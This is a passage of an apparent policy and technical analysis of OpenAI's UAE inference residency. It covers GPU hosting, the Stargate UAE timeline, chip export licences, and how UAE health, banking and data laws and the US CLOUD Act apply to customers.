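OpenAI accepts both alternatives as a basis for European residency, but for the UAE it lists only Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring. A UAE customer that OpenAI moved to Safety Retention might therefore lose local processing for that model, or might keep it under terms that OpenAI has not published. This is unlikely to affect many customers, but a ministry whose service has to stay in the country would benefit from settling the question in its contract.

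OpenAI scans all images and files for child sexual abuse material when customers submit them. If the scan finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, regardless of the customer's retention setting. It does not specify where that review takes place. A hospital that sends medical photographs of children may want to ask, since an automated scan could flag them by mistake.

### Whether local inference is faster

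OpenAI's El Hamzawi gave shorter delays as one reason for a bank to want processing in the country. Other vendors make the same argument. The communications company Telnyx, announcing its own Dubai service in *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live*, says sending a request abroad adds 200 to 400 milliseconds.

The speed of light in fibre sets a minimum for this delay. The distances below follow the shortest path over the Earth's surface from Abu Dhabi, and real cables are longer.

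| Destination | Distance | One round trip | Three round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 4,900 km | 49 ms | 147 ms |
| Northern Virginia | 11,400 km | 114 ms | 342 ms |

A request over an open connection needs one round trip. A new connection usually needs three: one to open it, one to agree on encryption keys, and one to send the question and receive the start of the answer. Telnyx's figure is therefore believable for a new connection to the United States, or to Europe over an indirect route, but it is too high as a general rule for software that keeps its connections open.

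Generating a long answer takes far longer than these network round trips. Price Per Token's *GPT 5.2 Pro API Pricing 2026* (2026) recorded an output speed of 82 tokens per second for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI does not list that model, a slower relative of GPT-5.2, for the UAE, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer (around 750 English words) takes about 12 seconds to generate. Avoiding one round trip to Virginia would save less than 1% of that time, and avoiding three would save just under 3%.

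The distance delays the start of an answer but has little effect on the rest, even when the answer is long, because the model sends its words in a continuous stream. GPT-5.2 Pro also took a median of 126 seconds to produce its first token, because it reasons before it answers, so a delay of a third of a second is hard to notice.

Software improvements can matter much more than distance. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing the model. That would cut more than three seconds from a 12-second answer, around 30 times the saving from avoiding one round trip to Virginia. OpenAI also sells an Ultrafast mode, which it said could run GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than normal. It offers that mode for GPT-6.1 Sol with American or European residency but not with UAE residency, so a company in Dubai that cares mainly about speed might get answers sooner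 from a GPU in Europe.

Distance matters more when answers are short or when one request has to wait for another. A model that labels a payment as normal or suspicious may write only a few tokens, so a third of a second of network delay could be most of the wait. An agent that makes 50 requests in sequence over an open connection would save at least 5.7 seconds compared with sending them to Virginia, or about 2.5 seconds compared with Frankfurt.

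People notice even brief pauses in live speech, and Telnyx says voice benefits most visibly from local processing. But OpenAI offers no UAE processing for its audio endpoints and no UAE residency for GPT-Live, so its customers cannot yet use the local GPUs for live speech.

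## Where the GPUs are

OpenAI promises to run inference for its UAE customers on GPUs inside the country, but it has not said publicly who runs those GPUs or which building they are in. Its residency pages name no data centre or hosting company in the UAE, and neither Middle East AI News nor tbreak named one in their coverage of the August announcement. The most likely host is Microsoft, which already had thousands of GPUs in the country. Nobody has confirmed this, but contract documents, construction reports and export licences support it.

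The closest thing to a named host for the GPUs is a report about data storage. In November 2025, Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported that customers could store their data in the UAE data centres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It added that OpenAI might also use its own local infrastructure as demand grew. If the report is right, OpenAI and Microsoft already had a working arrangement in the UAE. But storage and GPUs can be in different buildings and belong to different companies, so the report does not show who runs the models.

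### OpenAI's list of sub-processors

OpenAI publishes a list of its sub-processors, the companies that handle customer data on its behalf, and the countries where each may do so. The list that took effect on 30 April 2025 included one cloud infrastructure provider, Microsoft, which could handle the data in 16 countries, including the UAE (OpenAI, 2025). The version of 9 July 2026, still online on 12 August, included six cloud infrastructure providers.

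| Cloud provider | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 countries, including the UAE | 23 countries, including the UAE |
| CoreWeave | Not on the list | 5 countries, not the UAE |
| Oracle | Not on the list | 6 countries, not the UAE |
| Google | Not on the list | 6 countries, not the UAE |
| Amazon Web Services | Not on the list | United States only |
| Cerebras | Not on the list | United States and Canada |

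Microsoft was therefore the only cloud provider with a UAE entry both before and after inference began there. OpenAI had documented the service by 5 June 2026, so the July list should include whoever was hosting it.

An entry on the list shows only where a company may process data. Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, customers give a general authorisation for every company on the list and have 30 days to object when OpenAI adds one. The list is the same for every customer, and it doesn't show which provider handles a particular customer or prompt. Microsoft's UAE entry is at least six months older than OpenAI's offer of storage there, and Microsoft also has an entry for South Africa, where OpenAI offers no residency.

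The list is more useful for ruling companies out. If Oracle or Google had been running customers' prompts in the UAE in July, OpenAI should have listed the UAE next to that company's name. Neither G42, the state-backed Emirati AI company, nor its data centre business, Khazna, is on the list. OpenAI also lists its own subsidiaries, with processing in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Japan. The UAE's absence from those entries is weaker evidence against OpenAI running its own machines there, because the entries may describe where staff work.

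Even if Microsoft is the host, a customer does not know the address, because Microsoft's servers could be in a building that belongs to someone else. A landlord that provides the building, power and cooling but never touches the data may not count as a sub-processor. Khazna is an obvious candidate. According to S&P Global (2025), it had sites in three parts of Abu Dhabi, including Masdar City, and three parts of Dubai. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) reported in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that Microsoft is also G42's biggest customer, with a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a seat on its board.

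Two other companies on the July list may handle customer data in the UAE, but neither runs models. Salesforce provides customer support and sees only what a customer chooses to share in a support case. Cloudflare handles data at whichever of its data centres is closest to the user.

When OpenAI's models flag API content as breaking its rules, OpenAI may share samples with companies that help review it in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The retention settings OpenAI requires of UAE API customers should keep most of their content out of this process. For Enterprise and Edu, the content moderation entries cover only custom GPTs.

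### Microsoft's GPUs in the UAE

Microsoft said in a November 2025 statement about its $15.2 billion investment in the UAE that it had built up GPUs there with the combined computing power of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. In September it had also received US licences to ship much newer Nvidia GB300s, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

These figures measure computing power, and the number of physical chips is smaller. Fortune (2025) treated one of them as a chip count when it reported that Microsoft had "more than 21,000" Nvidia GPUs in the country. Some of Microsoft's chips were H100s and H200s, each of which does about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic, a common type in AI, as an A100. If it had only these newer chips, Microsoft would have had nearly 7,000, and any A100s would raise that number. A GB300 does about eight times as much as an A100, so the September licences probably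 cover around 7,500 physical chips. These estimates are rough because Microsoft did not publish its conversion rate.

Microsoft said it was using its UAE GPUs to provide access to models from OpenAI, among others. OpenAI's models were therefore probably running on Microsoft hardware in the country months before OpenAI offered inference residency, but they were serving customers of Azure, which sells a rival service.

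A company with permission to handle OpenAI's customer data in the UAE therefore had the chips and experience serving OpenAI's models on them. No other company has a comparable public record. OpenAI could still have made a private arrangement with someone else, or changed its sub-processor list after August.

### Stargate UAE

Judging by construction reports, inference residency probably does not run on Stargate UAE, the huge computing cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. tbreak gave the opposite impression in August by writing that the launch came as Stargate UAE "starts coming online in phases".

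The project dates from 15 May 2025, when the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site, to be powered by nuclear, solar and gas, that G42 would build and American companies would help operate.

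A week later, OpenAI announced that it would have a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, its first outside the United States under the Stargate programme. Its partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* identifies Khazna as the developer. The deal also committed the UAE to investing in Stargate sites in the United States.

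From the beginning, the partners had in mind customers like those now using inference residency. According to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, Larry Ellison of Oracle said the platform would let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect its data to the most advanced models.

The expected date for the first 200 megawatts has moved several times. OpenAI originally promised them for 2026. In November 2025, Middle East AI News reported that they were expected in the first quarter of 2026. The next month Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date as "before the end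 of this year". The war in the Gulf overlapped with part of this period.

On 8 December 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the same milestone. The partners would have to finish commissioning in about three weeks to keep OpenAI's original promise.

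The research group Epoch AI had reached a similar view of the site. Its entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November, listed the site's current power as zero and projected 200 megawatts for December. But the entry's latest satellite image was a year old, so Khazna's own announcement is better evidence.

The service OpenAI announced in August probably ran outside the Stargate buildings, because OpenAI had documented UAE inference by 5 June, six months before those buildings reached commissioning. A few machines could have started work in an unfinished building, but none of the partners reported this. By the same reasoning, the newer models that OpenAI added in the autumn must also have run on GPUs elsewhere.

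OpenAI may well move the service to Stargate UAE once the site is working. The move could show up in OpenAI's sub-processor list. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, and if G42 or Oracle handled customer data there, OpenAI would have to add that company to the list or extend its existing entry to cover the UAE. OpenAI would also have to notify customers, who can subscribe to email updates about changes to the list.

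The rest of the gigawatt will take longer. Epoch AI's median estimate for completing the full cluster is January 2028. Its most optimistic scenario assumed that work on eight more 100-megawatt buildings would start in December 2025 and take 18 months per building. But Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026, and 18 months from then is June 2028. G42 forecast in October 2025 that the full cluster would take three years, which now looks more realistic.

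### How many chips 200 megawatts could power

Stargate UAE's partners plan to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, each of which is a rack holding 72 chips. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that one rack draws about 140 kilowatts, according to The New Arab. The rest is arithmetic:

- 200 megawatts is 200,000 kilowatts, enough for about 1,430 racks.
- At 72 chips per rack, that is about 103,000 chips.

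This estimate assumes that all the power goes to the racks. Epoch AI treats the 200 megawatts as power for computing equipment alone, which supports the assumption. If a fifth of it went to cooling and other equipment instead, the site could power about 82,000 chips. A range of 80,000 to 100,000 chips seems fair.

The known export approvals do not cover enough GPUs to fill the first phase. In November 2025, the US government cleared G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, which would fill about 490 racks and draw 68 megawatts, around a third of the first phase's capacity. G42 would need further approvals to fill the rest, unless Oracle or another partner brings chips under its own licence. The US government may have granted some of these approvals or licences without announcing them.

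OpenAI has not published the number of GPUs it uses for UAE customers, and Stargate UAE's size is not a reliable measure of how large the inference service is. The August service most likely ran elsewhere, and the site could later also train models or serve people in other countries. OpenAI says Stargate UAE could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, an area with up to half the world's population.

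The service could also be very small. Patel and colleagues estimate that the weights of an advanced model, the numbers it learns in training, take up a few terabytes. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so a single rack could hold a complete copy of such a model and answer prompts. That rack would use less than a thousandth of the power in Stargate UAE's first phase. OpenAI would need more racks to handle heavy demand or to keep the service running if one failed, but customers cannot tell from the residency promise how many racks there are.

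### Permission from the United States

Exporting Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE requires permission from the US Commerce Department. A Biden administration rule would have restricted exports of AI chips to countries including the UAE. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, days before Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the campus, and has since relied on individual licences and an agreement with the UAE.

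In that agreement, the UAE committed to stringent measures against diversion, in which chips or access to them reach someone the US has not approved. The two governments also said they would strengthen know-your-customer checks on users of the computing power, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Patel and colleagues reported a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep 20% and American companies would get the rest. The Commerce Department did not mention a quota in its announcement.

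The US government has announced or confirmed fewer chips than that.

| Company | When | What the licences allow |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Under President Biden | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s, already in the UAE by November 2025 |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s |
| G42 | November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

Measured in GB300s, G42's approval is nearly five times as large as Microsoft's from September. The Edge Singapore reported that the US government gave G42 and the Saudi company Humain equal allowances on 19 November.

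Mubadala's Al Mubarak compared the G42 approval to going from 5 km an hour to about 250. He said the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figures unless he was not counting Microsoft's chips.

All of these permissions come with security conditions, but the public descriptions are brief. Microsoft wrote that its earlier licences required it to meet strong cybersecurity and national security conditions, and that the September ones involved updated and stringent safeguards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals for G42 and Humain depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising those requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. This would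 also help UAE customers see what the operators of their GPUs have to report to the US government.

### Model weights abroad

Running a model in the UAE means keeping a copy of its weights there. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model without OpenAI's permission or safeguards, so OpenAI has to protect the weights in each new region where it runs inference.

Biden's rescinded rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, as well as chips. According to Fortune, the UAE's ambassador in Washington has said that the new arrangement sets a "Gold Standard" for securing both models and chips. But the licence conditions are not public, so it is unclear what, if anything, the US government requires for weights.

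Patel and colleagues suggested four layers of protection for weights in the Gulf:

- **Cybersecurity.** Operators isolate customers from one another and hire friendly hackers to find weaknesses first.
- **Hardware.** The weights stay in secure storage that customers' software cannot reach, and the operator monitors and limits the speed of any connection that could carry them out.
- **Physical security.** Cameras cover the site, and inspectors arrive unannounced to count the servers.
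- **Staff.** Operators run background checks and train people to spot bribery and planted employees.

The speed limit is especially useful for inference because answers are tiny compared with the model's weights. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 3 terabytes of weights in 40 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the theft would take four weeks, giving the operator much more time to notice, yet the connection could still carry about 250 long answers every second.

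Security could be one reason the UAE gets new models late, although a shortage of suitable GPUs would explain the delay equally well.

### The dispute over chip exports to the UAE

Supporters of the exports see them as a way to stay ahead of China. The Middle East Institute calls the contest between the two countries a "compute marathon", led by whoever has the most computing power available, and argues that the US has to build with partners abroad to outscale China. Patel and colleagues add that American data centres are running into the limits of the power grid, while the Gulf has cheap energy and plenty of capital. Selling to the Gulf now also ties the region to American technology while China's Huawei still has too few AI chips to export.

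Patel and colleagues argue that most of the computing power would go to American companies, contrary to some people's worry that the Gulf would take chips those companies need. Under the reported quota, American companies would get 400,000 chips a year.

Under this argument, a GPU in Abu Dhabi counts as part of American capacity. That is reasonable only while American companies control it and can keep it running, and the war in the Gulf has made this less certain.

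Critics' main objection is that chips sold to the UAE could end up in China. The UAE has close ties with China, and The New Arab gives those ties as the reason for earlier US restrictions on sending advanced technology to the country. Patel and colleagues consider diversion to China unlikely, since American companies or firms closely linked to them would run most of the hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that diversion was not difficult to prevent, because someone could visit a data centre and count the racks. Nvidia has suggested software that reports where each chip is, but Patel and colleagues prefer inspections because a person with physical access could fake the location.

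Counting racks would reveal missing chips, but not whether a Chinese company, or anyone else the US wants to exclude, was using chips that never left Abu Dhabi. To detect that, the US depends on know-your-customer checks, which are harder to get right. Patel and colleagues give the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which made most of the processors in Huawei's Ascend AI chips because another company, Sophgo, had placed the orders. If TSMC can misjudge who its customer is, so can a cloud provider that rents out GPUs by the hour. This kind of access seems a more serious problem than smuggling, and the public licence terms are too vague to show how well the US has dealt with it.

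OpenAI's customers pose less of a risk than companies that rent GPUs directly, because they send prompts to a model that OpenAI controls and cannot use the hardware to train a model of their own design. Export conditions could still affect them. A know-your-customer condition in the host's export licence may be one reason OpenAI requires separate approval for UAE API projects.

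## What UAE law requires

OpenAI presents UAE inference as helping organisations that face local rules on where their data may go. Those rules differ widely by sector. Federal law bars hospitals from processing patient data abroad without an official exception, while ordinary private companies may send personal data out of the country on fairly relaxed terms. Banks, government bodies and firms in the two financial free zones are subject to other rules.

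Inference in the UAE matters most when a rule covers processing as well as storage. Even then, a commitment to run it on GPUs there may not satisfy the rule, because OpenAI allows some processing of customer content, such as text extraction, to happen elsewhere.

### The general data protection law

The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law No. (45) of 2021* is the country's general law on personal data. It binds organisations in the UAE and those abroad that process the data of people in the UAE. It does not require anyone to store or process data in the country, but it sets conditions for "cross-border processing", which includes displaying, transmitting or retrieving personal data outside the UAE.

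A company may transfer data to places that the data regulator has approved because they have adequate data protection laws or a treaty with the UAE. For other places, the company needs one of several grounds, such as a contract that holds the recipient to the law's standards or the person's explicit consent.

A consultancy in Dubai could therefore use a ChatGPT workspace whose model runs abroad, as long as it had a suitable contract. Inference in the UAE would reduce its cross-border processing but not end it. For example, if OpenAI extracted the text of a client's CV on a server in another country, the consultancy would still have to note this in its processing records and tell the client beforehand what protections apply.

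Much of this is still theoretical. The law dates from September 2021, and the Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months. It had not done so by June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The firm adds that nobody had clearly been put in charge of supervising private companies, and that the data office named in the law never became fully operational. Once the regulations are issued, companies will have six months to comply, which the Cabinet can extend by another six.

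The law also does not cover many organisations OpenAI hopes to attract with UAE inference. It does not apply to government bodies, to health or banking data governed by separate legislation, or to companies in free zones with their own data protection rules.

### The new AI and data authority

On 14 June 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a federal authority for AI and data. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* describes the authority's purpose as bringing public data, AI and digital government into one national system. The authority absorbs the data office, the government's AI office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator.

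The authority's remit includes proposing legislation, setting standards for data and AI, and getting federal bodies to comply with them. Morgan Lewis reports that businesses expect it to finish the data protection regulations and begin enforcing the law, but that its priorities are not yet clear. If it does both, a list of approved countries would help OpenAI's customers most, because it would determine where text extraction could lawfully happen.

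None of the announced functions involves approving individual AI services for hospitals or banks. Those organisations still have to deal with their own regulators.

### Health data

Under Article 13 of the UAE's *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019*, data about health services provided in the UAE may not be stored, processed, generated or transferred outside the country unless a health authority has issued a decision that allows it. The law also applies in the free zones. Anyone who breaks Article 13 faces a fine of AED 500,000 to AED 700,000 (about $136,000 to $191,000). The health authority can also fine a health facility up to AED 1 million and suspend or cancel its access to the national patient data system.

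The wording covers much more than running a model. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Encyclopedia of Health Legislation* (2023) translates the definition of processing as creating, entering, modifying, updating or deleting information electronically. A model that summarises a patient's notes creates health information, so the location of the GPU clearly matters. Software that turns a scanned letter into text probably creates information too, and a server abroad that only relays a prompt helps transmit it outside the country. Article 13 has no exemption for encrypted data or for data that spends only a second abroad. The Arabic text prevails over any translation, so a hospital should have a lawyer check these terms in the original.

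Removing patients' names might not help either, because Article 13 covers data related to health services provided in the UAE, whether or not it identifies someone.

The health ministry created ten exceptions in Ministerial Resolution 51 of 2021. According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Department of Health- Abu Dhabi Clarifies Cross-Border Health Data Laws*, they include scientific research, insurance claims, reports on the side effects of medicines, and data from wearable devices. Routine summaries of hospital notes don't obviously fit any of these.

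Abu Dhabi applies the rules more strictly. In 2022 its health department issued a circular about its own standards that did not mention the federal exceptions. Baker McKenzie (2022) took this as a sign that the department expected strict adherence. In a May 2025 webinar, department officials accepted that exceptions were available, but described them as time for companies to move their systems into the UAE. An exception lasts up to a year, and a company can renew it only by showing progress with its localisation plan. The officials said the data and processing must eventually be completely cut off from the company's global technology and security resources.

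That would be hard for OpenAI to accept if the department applied it literally. OpenAI develops its models and runs its wider service from outside the UAE, and its residency promise does not include separating the UAE service from the rest of the company.

The officials also said that a company needs no exception to use a cloud service that stores and processes health data in the UAE. It still has to contact the department and complete an application.

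The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025) has the clearest rule on AI. It applies to the emirate's licensed healthcare entities, whether they use AI for clinical, financial or administrative work. All of an AI system's computing and storage must be in the UAE, including the disaster recovery site. Development and support staff may connect to the system remotely only from inside the country.

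OpenAI's standard promise falls short of this in at least two ways. "Compute" naturally includes the ordinary processors that OpenAI may use abroad, and OpenAI makes no commitment about where its engineers sit. Under the rule on backup sites, an Abu Dhabi hospital also could not plan to switch to GPUs in Europe if those in the UAE failed. The department had scheduled a revision of the standard for October 2026, so a hospital should ask for the current version.

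The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Abu Dhabi Healthcare Information and Cyber Security Standard* (2024) also binds technology and service providers in the emirate that process health information. It could apply to OpenAI, its hosting company or both.

### Banks

The Central Bank of the UAE supervises banks outside the two financial zones. Its main rule for a service like OpenAI's is the Outsourcing Regulation for Banks (Circular 14/2021). As issued in 2021, the regulation requires a bank to keep its "master system of record" in the UAE. This record is all the data the bank needs for its core activities, including confidential customer data. A foreign bank's branch can ask to keep an up-to-date copy in the UAE instead.

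The regulation also requires a bank to get the central bank's non-objection before it outsources a material activity. The bank can share confidential customer data outside the UAE, and so have it processed abroad, only with the central bank's approval and the customer's written consent.

The central bank's Consumer Protection Standards, also from 2021, cover disclosure, sales, fees, lending, complaints and data protection. Under the data protection rules, a bank should collect only the customer data it needs and keep it confidential. It should also get the customer's consent before passing the data to a third party, even if the model runs in Abu Dhabi.

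Banks have been asking about this since before OpenAI offered UAE inference. In *Request for Confirmation on Data Residency for Azure OpenAI PTUs*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Ramakrishnan (2025) cited the outsourcing circular and asked whether any data would leave the country when a customer ran OpenAI's models on reserved capacity in Microsoft's UAE data centres. The question covered inference, memory, sampled prompts, logs and abuse monitoring.

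An anonymous reply said that inference was designed to stay in the UAE, but Microsoft did not guarantee this for monitoring, which might involve partial samples of prompts. Ramakrishnan accepted the answer. This anonymous forum post is weak evidence of Microsoft's policy, and it concerns Microsoft's service rather than OpenAI's. The question is more useful, because a bank could put the same list to OpenAI.

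### Government bodies

The general data protection law excludes government data, so ministries look to security policy. The UAE Cybersecurity Council sets national policy on cloud security, and the Dubai Electronic Security Center certifies cloud providers that serve Dubai's government. Whether an agency can use OpenAI will depend on how it classifies its data and whether its security officials accept the provider. A ministry could easily be allowed to use OpenAI for a public brochure but not for a draft cabinet decision.

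TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* reported on 8 December 2026 that a new federal law lets federal bodies use AI to carry out their functions without amending each existing law. These bodies must assess the risks, keep humans in charge and tell people when AI has played a material role in a decision that affects them. The law also covers outside companies that carry out government tasks.

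The radio station's summary mentions confidentiality and cybersecurity but no rule on where a model must run. The Cabinet could still add one, since it will issue general rules and may issue others for particular sectors. A ministry that signs a long contract with OpenAI now might want the right to end it if those rules require more than local GPUs.

### The two financial zones

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are free zones with their own commercial laws, courts and financial regulators. Each also has its own data protection law, the DIFC's from 2020 and ADGM's from 2021. Neither law requires companies to keep data in the UAE. Both allow transfers to places with adequate protection, or to other places under safeguards such as standard contract clauses.

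Under these laws, the rest of the UAE counts as outside the zone. An asset manager in the DIFC that sends client data to a GPU in Abu Dhabi is making an external transfer, as it would be if the GPU were in Frankfurt. Sending the data to Frankfurt could even be simpler, because the DIFC recognises EU countries' data protection as adequate but not the UAE mainland's. Inference in the UAE may still appeal to the firm's clients, but it does little to help the firm comply with the zone's transfer rules.

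Firms in the zones also have more reason to expect enforcement. Morgan Lewis reports that the data protection commissioners in both zones already issue decisions, impose sanctions and publish guidance, independently of the federal law.

### How OpenAI's two commitments compare with the rules

The table compares storage alone with storage plus GPU inference. It assumes OpenAI's standard terms, without any extra commitments in the customer's contract.

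| Rule | Storage in the UAE only | Storage and inference in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Federal data protection law | Satisfied, if the company has a valid ground for processing abroad | Satisfied, if the company has a valid ground for whatever still happens abroad |
| Federal health data law | Not satisfied without an official exception | Dependent on approval, because extraction and routing may happen abroad |
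| Abu Dhabi health AI standard | Not satisfied | Not satisfied unless all computing and support access also stay in the UAE |
| Central bank outsourcing regulation | Dependent on approval | Dependent on approval if the activity is material or confidential data may leave |
| Central bank consumer protection standards | Dependent on customer consent | Dependent on customer consent |
| Government cloud and security policy | Dependent on approval | Dependent on approval |
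| DIFC and ADGM data protection laws | Satisfied, with transfer safeguards | Satisfied, with transfer safeguards |

UAE inference therefore helps most with health data and confidential banking data, but under the standard terms it is not clearly enough to comply with the law in either sector. The health entries follow a strict reading of the law. A regulator could decide that brief, encrypted routing through another country is acceptable, but a hospital would want that decision in writing.

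### A hospital summarising patient notes

Suppose a hospital in Abu Dhabi wants a model to summarize each patient's notes on one page for the next doctor. Some notes are typed, and others are scanned letters from other clinics.

If OpenAI committed to storing data in the UAE but not to running inference there, it could run the model abroad. The hospital would then risk breaking Article 13 every time it asked for a summary, even if OpenAI saved every summary in the UAE, because the law covers processing separately from storage.

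With UAE inference, the GPU work stays in the country, but three questions remain:

- **The scanned letters.** If the hospital uploads them to ChatGPT, OpenAI may extract their text abroad. The hospital can avoid this by extracting the text on its own computers and sending typed text through the API.
- **The route.** Even typed text may pass through a server in another country, and OpenAI has not promised to decrypt UAE requests inside the UAE. The hospital cannot fix this on its own and needs a written commitment from OpenAI.
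- **People.** A support engineer who connects from California would breach the Abu Dhabi standard. So might a doctor who opens a summary while travelling, and OpenAI excludes data that leaves a region because of where the user is.

The hospital then has to apply to the Department of Health. It would help to include a diagram of every server that can access readable patient data, together with OpenAI's written answers on routing and support.

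The Abu Dhabi standard also has requirements beyond location. Clinicians must keep the final say, and patients must be able to opt out of AI services where applicable. The hospital must also keep a traceable log of the system's inputs and outputs. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI would not keep these, so the hospital would need to store the log itself.

UAE law also requires technical documentation of the model's architecture and training logic, which OpenAI does not publish in detail for its closed models. This requirement could be harder to meet than the rule on location, because moving servers would not help.

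### A bank screening customer complaints

Suppose a Dubai bank supervised by the central bank receives thousands of complaints a month. It wants a model to label each one by subject and urgency so that staff can deal with possible fraud first. The complaints contain names, account numbers and descriptions of payments.

The bank can easily meet the master record rule without OpenAI's storage commitment, by keeping the original complaints in its own UAE systems and sending OpenAI only copies.

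The confidentiality rules are harder to meet. If the model runs abroad, the bank is sharing confidential data outside the UAE, and it needs the central bank's approval and its customers' written consent. Getting consent from someone who has just sent an angry complaint may not be practical. The bank could rely on its account terms, but it would have to check that customers had agreed to this kind of sharing.

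UAE inference removes the main reason for the data to leave. The bank can reduce the remaining exposure by extracting text from attachments itself and replacing names and account numbers with codes before sending it. The model doesn't need an account number to recognise a complaint about a stolen card. The bank's case is therefore stronger than the hospital's, because a complaint without identifying details may no longer count as confidential customer data, whereas Article 13 doesn't clearly exempt health data with those details removed. But identifying details are hard to remove completely from free text, since a customer may mention an employer or neighbour that reveals who they are.

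The bank should also decide whether the screening is material outsourcing. If staff still read every complaint and the model only changes the order in which they do so, a failure would cause delays. If the model closes complaints on its own, an error could leave a fraud victim without help, and the bank would have a weaker case for going ahead without the central bank's non-objection.

### American law still applies

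A GPU in Abu Dhabi is subject to UAE law, but OpenAI is an American company and remains subject to US law. US courts can give it orders about data it holds abroad.

The main statute is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering a case in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland in response to a US warrant. The Act requires providers of communications and remote computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. OpenAI very likely counts as such a provider, because it stores and processes data for the public over a network. If Microsoft hosts the UAE service, investigators would have a second American company to approach.

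Under the CLOUD Act, US investigators still need legal process in a particular case to obtain data from foreign servers. For the content of someone's messages, that normally means a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should seek a business's data from the business itself where practical, rather than from its cloud provider.

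OpenAI can only hand over data it has, so the API's retention settings matter as much as the location of the GPU. If a bank uses Chat Completions under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI will have almost nothing to produce later. A ChatGPT workspace, however, may hold years of conversations in the UAE that OpenAI can retrieve.

OpenAI could challenge an order in two main ways:

- **The statutory challenge.** A provider has 14 days to ask the court to change or cancel an order if the customer is neither American nor resident in the US, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government needs a special data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, but the UAE is not known to, so this option is probably closed.
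- **Comity.** This is the older principle that courts should take account of other countries' laws. A judge can weigh how important the data is, whether investigators could get it another way, and how seriously disclosure would harm the other country's interests. The health data law would give OpenAI a good argument here, since sending patient records to the United States could break Article 13. But the judge could still enforce the order.

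A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the order, so the hospital or bank would not know to object. Customers can ask OpenAI to commit in the contract to notifying them when the law allows and to challenging orders that conflict with UAE law.

Most customers will probably never face such an order. But the small chance of a foreign court gaining access to their files may matter more to a ministry or a state-owned company than to a retailer.

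### What customer-held keys change

Some cloud services let customers hold the encryption keys for their stored data. Where OpenAI agrees to this, its systems would need permission from the customer's key service each time they opened a saved conversation. The customer could refuse or withdraw permission altogether.

After that, anyone who obtained the stored files would get only scrambled data. The CLOUD Act does not itself require a provider to decrypt data it cannot decrypt. Customer-held keys therefore offer real protection for old conversations, particularly if the customer keeps the keys on its own equipment in the UAE. If it keeps them with an American cloud company, a US court could send that company an order too.

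The keys protect much less while the service is running. OpenAI's systems must have permission to open conversations that employees are using, so OpenAI can still access the readable text during that time. The model and any text extraction software also need readable text, regardless of who holds the key to the saved copy.

Article 13 covers encrypted health data as well as unencrypted data, so the keys do not change how it applies. Regulations from 2020 in the Abu Dhabi Department of Health's collection prohibit sending patient information electronically unless it is encrypted. Encryption is therefore an additional requirement for hospitals and does not permit them to send data abroad.

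### The powers of the UAE authorities

UAE law gives the authorities ways to obtain data held in the country. Under the health data law, for example, a hospital can disclose patient information without the patient's consent if the judicial authorities request it, or if a health authority requests it for inspection or to protect public health.

The general data protection law also allows processing without consent for judicial or security procedures, or where the public interest requires it. The law does not cover personal data held by security and judicial authorities, so its protections do not apply to the copy those authorities receive.

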